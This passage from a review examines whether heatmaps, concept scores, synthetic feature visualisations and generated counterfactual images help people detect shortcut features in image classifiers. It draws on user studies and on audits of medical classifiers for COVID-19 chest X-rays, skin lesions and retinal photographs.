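In the user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. The explanations were of three kinds: SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture; TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a named concept; and influence functions, which find the training pictures that most affected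 a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, unwarned | Faulty network, unwarned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the faulty network, and that only TCAV led warned people to do so. The table supports this, but it also shows that SmoothGrad and TCAV made unwarned people somewhat less confident in the faulty network. People who saw either explanation rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the two networks the same.

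Heatmaps can also wrongly suggest that a sound network relies on a false cue. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marks only the false cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. For dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for a sound network that ignored the tag. Integrated Gradients did little better, scoring 0.79 for the faulty network and 0.77 for the sound one. A user who checked such a map for the tag would find it whether or not the network used it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

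Another test compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on pictures without the cue. For gradient maps of hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues take results like this to mean that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue, yet by their own rule of thumb 0.37 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The number lacks a reference point, such as the similarity between two sound networks from separate training runs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to *Post hoc Explanations*. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

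None of the explanations in the user study came from a generative model. The closest counterpart is GIFT's driving-scene test, where most people could find the planted bias from counterfactual images.

### Generated edits against a sorted grid

Asking people whether a classifier is fit for use may be a poor way to find out what they have noticed about it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people would approve a network even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants which attributes the network used.

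The pictures show two kinds of imaginary animal, Peeky and Stretchy, which are built from blocks and differ in the position of one pair of legs. In the training data, the researchers also linked the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks to the class. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class. The network was 96.7% accurate.

The researchers divided 240 people into three groups. One group saw rows of counterfactual images in which an animal gradually changes class. Another saw concepts that a program had found in the network's activations, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. The baseline group saw 50 unaltered pictures sorted into five columns by the network's logit. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

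The counterfactual images needed no separate image generator, because the network can run backwards. It turns a picture x into features z = φ(x) and computes the logit w·z + b. Adding αw to the features changes the logit by α‖w‖², and running the network in reverse gives the edited picture, φ⁻¹(z + αw). This removes the main objection to generative probing, which is that an external generator could add or hide something.

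The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people who remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task.

| Explanation | All | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted pictures | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

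This comparison is nearly direct, because highlighted regions and generated edits were tested with the same questions about the same network. The edits scored 52 points higher. Several people who saw the concepts said that the highlighting covered the whole animal. Colour, shape and rotation all occupy the same pixels, so the highlighting gave them no way to choose among the three, whereas an edit can change the colour without changing the shape.

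The size of the gap may not be typical, though. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures with overlapping attributes because these are hard for saliency maps. The discovered concepts also correlated only weakly with the logit, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary saliency map.

The edits had no significant overall advantage over the sorted pictures. They made the legs and the colour easier to identify, but the background harder. Among the people who saw the edits, 21 noticed a slight change in the background, and 12 of these concluded that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues count this as an error because the background's effect had no consistent direction. The answer had some basis, though, since changing only the background moved the logit by a median of 0.52, almost as much as changing the block shape (0.58).

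A sorted grid takes little effort to make, and anyone comparing explanation methods should probably include one. It did well here partly because every relevant attribute was visible in the 50 pictures and the researchers supplied a list of five candidates. It could not have revealed a trigger that none of the pictures contained.

### Learning a rule from heatmaps

Ordinary attribution maps can teach people something general about a classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for an experiment with six attribution methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures, each with the network's prediction and a heatmap, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. The new pictures had no heatmaps, so participants could succeed only by applying a rule they had learned.

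There were three tasks, each with a different network. The first network told huskies from wolves but relied on the background. The second distinguished two families of leaves, which is difficult for non-botanists. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. One control group saw only the predictions, and another saw maps of regions that stand out to the eye, made without using the network. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks, in per cent, for these controls and three of the six methods.

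| Shown during the study phase | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points for huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad helped significantly with both the animals and the leaves. No method helped with foxes.

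The first result is the best evidence here that a person can gain class-level knowledge from a handful of heatmaps. It also meets Casper and colleagues' condition, because the pictures contained the fault. The network had misclassified half of the examples, so people could see a husky labelled "wolf" with the snow behind it highlighted.

Colin and colleagues propose that the maps failed for foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map marks the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width or their shape. As evidence, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look in each task. The regions were most alike for foxes, and maps were generally less useful where similarity was higher. This pattern rests on only three pairs of classes, but it agrees with what people wrote about overlapping attributes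 in the Peeky and Stretchy study. An edited picture in which the ears narrow until the label changes would show that the network responds to width, but Colin and colleagues did not test generated images.

The results also count against automatic scores, because deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the animal and leaf images.

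### Synthetic pictures against photographs

Two experiments by a research group in Tübingen tested whether synthetic pictures help people predict what activates an internal unit. Both used Inception-V1 and compared synthetic pictures made with the method of Olah and colleagues with real photographs.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right close to 50% of the time without references, 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs from ImageNet. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, 72% against 91%, and experts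 did no better than laypeople.

The photographs had an advantage because the test pictures were also photographs that strongly activated the unit. Participants could look for a matching scene without working out which part of it mattered. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should above all account for a network's behaviour on natural pictures. That standard is fair for everyday use, but it leaves out the ability to find unnatural triggers, which is the main reason for synthesising pictures.

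A harder task removes most of this advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed 323 crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. To answer, the workers had to know which part mattered. Each worker saw only one kind of reference image, or none.

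Accuracy was 60% without references and 67% with synthetic pictures. Photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic pictures, gave almost the same result. A simple rule that ignores the unit and keeps the main object uncovered scored 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd.

One of the conditions amounts to a test of attribution. The researchers used occlusion to find the most important patch in each reference photograph, then blurred everything else to show people where to look, as a good heatmap would. People were about as accurate with these photographs as with synthetic pictures, so neither kind of explanation beat the other on this task, and neither was much better than no explanation.

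Both experiments studied internal units and used Olah's 2017 method, and later work limits how far their results generalise. The 2023 user study of MACO set a similar task for whole classes, and MACO's pictures helped people while those made by Olah's method did not. The negative result therefore applies to the older method, not to synthetic pictures in general. The raters who preferred EnergyDPS in 2026 judged only how clear its pictures were, so their preference doesn't show that newer diffusion methods make a network easier to predict.

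### Ratings that use heatmaps as the standard

The DiffExplainer and DEXTER studies also asked people to judge images, but their questions used regions that heatmaps had highlighted in real photographs as the reference. In the study by Pennisi and colleagues, 100 students reportedly gave DiffExplainer's images an average of 3.08 for resemblance to those regions, against 2.40 for feature attack, which alters a photograph to increase a unit's activation. Carnemolla and colleagues had 100 people judge DEXTER's images.

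Pennisi and colleagues cite their user study as evidence that realistic generated images separate core from spurious features better than activation heatmaps do. The study's ratings can't support that claim because they measure how closely the generated images resemble the heatmaps, so no image could score better than a perfect match. If the heatmaps are mostly correct, the ratings can be used to compare generative methods with one another. To compare generation with attribution, the researchers could have shown some people the heatmaps and others the generated images, then asked both groups which new photographs would activate the unit.

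## Audits of medical image classifiers

Mistakes by a medical classifier can harm patients, and its auditors don't know in advance which faults an explanation should reveal, as the researchers who planted faults in classifiers did. Auditors have looked for faults with both heatmaps and generated images, then checked the results by editing images directly, testing on data from other hospitals or consulting the medical literature.

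### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks to find out what such networks learn. One dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from a US hospital. The other dataset came from a single region of Spain.

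AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources but 0.76 on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first dataset. Both times, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. This suggests that they relied on differences between the sources, but the fall in AUC doesn't identify those differences.

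The heatmaps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines (here, COVID-negative X-rays). They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the letters that label the patient's left or right side.

The researchers trained a CycleGAN, which has two generators, one that makes negative X-rays look positive and one that does the reverse. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is consistent with real disease, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The researchers trained the CycleGAN without using the COVID-19 classifiers, so its edits reflect differences between the two groups of X-rays, whether or not a classifier responds to them.

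DeGrave and colleagues infer that the GAN altered most of the features the classifiers used, because the classifiers reliably assigned the edited X-rays to the new class. The result supports the weaker conclusion that the edits altered enough of those features to change the decision. For example, removing the snow reverses the toy dog sled classifier's positive decision even though the dogs are unchanged.

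The heatmaps and the GAN both suggested that the classifier relied on side markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches raised it more. The positive X-ray's probability fell but stayed above 98%, so the classifier also relied heavily on other features.

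They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. This raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5. The heatmap highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so a heatmap of the original X-ray could not have revealed this shortcut. The researchers later repeated both tests on a random sample of X-rays and got similar results.

Side markers look different in the two datasets, so the networks' poor results on external data would be explained in part if they relied on these markers. But when the researchers cropped every X-ray to its centre, which removed the text, and retrained the networks, external performance did not improve. The networks probably switched to other shortcuts.

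An external test can also miss some shortcuts. In both datasets, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and a network could learn to predict sex from the X-rays with an AUC above 0.94. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use sex and still do well at another hospital. The effects of sex are spread across an X-ray, and neither the heatmaps nor the GAN clearly highlighted them. However, the sex-prediction result does not show that the COVID-19 classifiers used this shortcut.

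Training on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and the same period reduced the problem. In DeGrave, networks trained this way reached an external AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for those trained on the Spanish dataset, despite using about a twentieth as many images.

Several teams that built the original classifiers had published heatmaps for one to three X-rays and noticed no shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts by looking at heatmaps of many X-rays, so the earlier teams may have missed them more because they examined so few images than because of limits in attribution itself. The type of heatmap can also matter. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, while finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing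 tubes and annotations.

### Five classifiers of skin lesions

Heatmaps are less useful for a skin lesion, because its colour, texture and pattern overlap, as the attributes of Peeky and Stretchy do. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) therefore used generated images to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were publicly available phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two were academic classifiers (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and one was modelled on the winner of a melanoma classification contest.

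For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on ordinary clinical photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. The generator edits a picture of a lesion until the classifier's score reaches a chosen level. Each picture yields two versions, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. In an earlier version of the method, the generator also learned to make its pictures resemble real images with the target score, which could introduce changes that don't affect the classifier's score. The researchers removed that part of the training.

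Two dermatologists examined pairs made from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs for each classifier, without knowing which version was which. At first they described the differences in their own words, but later they mostly chose from a list compiled from those descriptions. Each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours for all 960 pairs, at about 30 minutes per 20 pairs.

For all five classifiers, they most often noted a difference in how dark the lesion was. Many pairs also differed in the number of colours in the lesion, and some in its pigment network or in a blue-white veil, all of which dermatologists also use. Other differences lay outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint.

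The pairs also showed the direction of an effect. Four classifiers treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant in both types of image. ModelDerm treated them as less likely to be malignant in dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data.

DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma, as the generated pairs had suggested. The researchers take this as confirmation that the attributes in general influence the classifiers. The test is strong evidence for colour, but they had no reliable way to add a pigment network or remove hair without changing something else, so their findings about those attributes depend on the generators.

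How often the dermatologists noticed an attribute is also an unreliable measure of its importance. A subtle change may affect the score a lot but escape notice, and a generator may produce some changes more readily than others. Explanations of why an attribute affects the score are even more speculative. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggesting that a classifier's training images may have shown many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some results for clinical photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair usually shifted the classifiers' predictions toward benign.

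### Eight tasks and an expert panel

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx, their GAN-based editing method, to eight tasks involving photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists watched the attributes change and proposed explanations. The table gives one attribute for each task.

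| Label | Change that raised its score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Dimmer reflection from the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Stand-in for sex and age |
| Poor blood sugar control | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
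| Male sex | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Contradicts earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
| Black race | Lower collarbones | Probably patient position |

The known signs are a useful check on the method because nobody specified them in advance. Eyeliner is the clearest shortcut. The researchers had trained the same network to predict sex, and adding eyeliner also raised its score for "female". Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier may be using makeup to predict it.

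For the other attributes, the panel mostly relied on published research and statistics about the datasets, which risks fitting an explanation to a known result. For example, the classifier linked higher collarbones to White rather than Black race. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, which made up 76% of the X-rays of White patients in this dataset and 69% of those of Black patients. This explanation is plausible, but the panel arrived at it after seeing the result. It had expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, and that would have implied the opposite link. Testing the classifier separately on bedside and standing X-rays would be more convincing.

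The possible new sign of diabetes needs similar caution. Lang and colleagues intended to study classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but the one for blood sugar control reached only 0.70. As with glasses and perceived age, the cue may have little to do with the condition.

The selection of attributes could also hide a shortcut. A program kept an attribute only if changing it clearly moved the prediction in at least roughly 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of those of one class, so it would miss a cue that matters in fewer images. An expert then chose 15 of the remaining 42 attributes for the panel to discuss, partly because they were clear and looked realistic. Those criteria make a panel's work easier but favour evidence that doctors already recognise.

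### Heatmaps for locating disease

Doctors may also use a heatmap to find the disease rather than to audit the classifier. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared eight kinds of saliency map with networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. All eight did worse than those networks, and each failed at least one of the study's criteria. When the classifier's weights were randomised, five kinds of map changed too little on one dataset, and two changed too little on another.

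A poor result may reflect the classifier rather than the map, as with the pointing game. Either way, a doctor who takes the bright region to be the site of the disease will be misled, so the study's advice to use a detection or segmentation network when location matters is sound.

A test that doesn't involve the location of the disease also gave poor results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) applies a measure similar to insertion to maps for a chest X-ray classifier. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random selection (0.683), while Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.735. The researchers advise caution about this measure because some of the maps that looked most focused to them scored badly. This caution is reasonable, although a map can look focused without being faithful.

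### A decision about one patient

An audit might show that a classifier responds to both an enlarged heart and a dark image. If the classifier labels a dark X-ray "abnormal", the doctor still needs to know which feature produced the label, because only an enlarged heart is a reason to order more tests. Lang and colleagues accept that their method may not explain a particular output, and they don't propose it for clinical use.

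A heatmap is quick to compute and uses the patient's own image. It could warn the doctor that a label depends on a side marker, but it can't isolate the effect of darkness, which has no location to highlight. An edited version of the patient's image can help show such effects. In one case from the dermatology audit, Scanoma wrongly called a lesion malignant, and the edited images pointed to its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team would have taken a biopsy for the same reason. In another false positive, the edits pointed partly to a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin, which is a much weaker reason to operate.

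The doctor's simplest option is often to change the suspected feature, for example by brightening the X-ray, and run the classifier again. This requires no generator, but someone must first know that brightness is worth checking, which a class-level audit can reveal.

### Generators trained on medical data

Medical datasets are often small and unbalanced, which makes the generators harder to trust. In the dermatology audit, all five classifiers did poorly on DDI, a collection with a wide range of skin tones. After filtering, DDI contained only 282 images, too few to train the generators, so the researchers instead used dermoscopic images, which show mostly light skin. The audit therefore could not explain the classifiers' poor performance on DDI.

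The generators often darkened the surrounding skin to make a lesion look malignant to a classifier. This could mean that the classifiers treat dark skin as evidence of melanoma, or that they respond to poor lighting. Either would be a serious fault, but each would need a different remedy. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which was true, because a generator may change skin tone and lighting together.

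A generator can also omit a finding. In an extreme case, the GAN trained without the retinal disease classifier produced only healthy eyes. Rare diseases are especially likely to be lost, because a generator that has seen few examples may smooth them away. A generator may also add false findings. One trained on COVID-19 images from journal figures can learn to add arrows, which are easy to spot, but a false shadow in the lung would be much harder to distinguish from disease.

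Removing flawed images reduces this risk but may bias the audit. In the dermatology audit, the researchers excluded a picture for all five classifiers if any one classifier's version failed the quality check. Generators may draw unusual lesions less well, so the audit may describe the classifiers' behaviour on common lesions better than on rare ones.

Newer generators produce more realistic images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly tell its edited retinal images from real ones. *RoentMod* (2026) uses synthetic edits of chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. Realism helps because an obvious artefact could itself change the classifier's score, but specialists can't tell from a realistic image whether the generator has left something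 out. An auditor could check for omissions by having the generator reconstruct real images with a known abnormality, then seeing whether the abnormality is still visible and the classifier's score stays the same.
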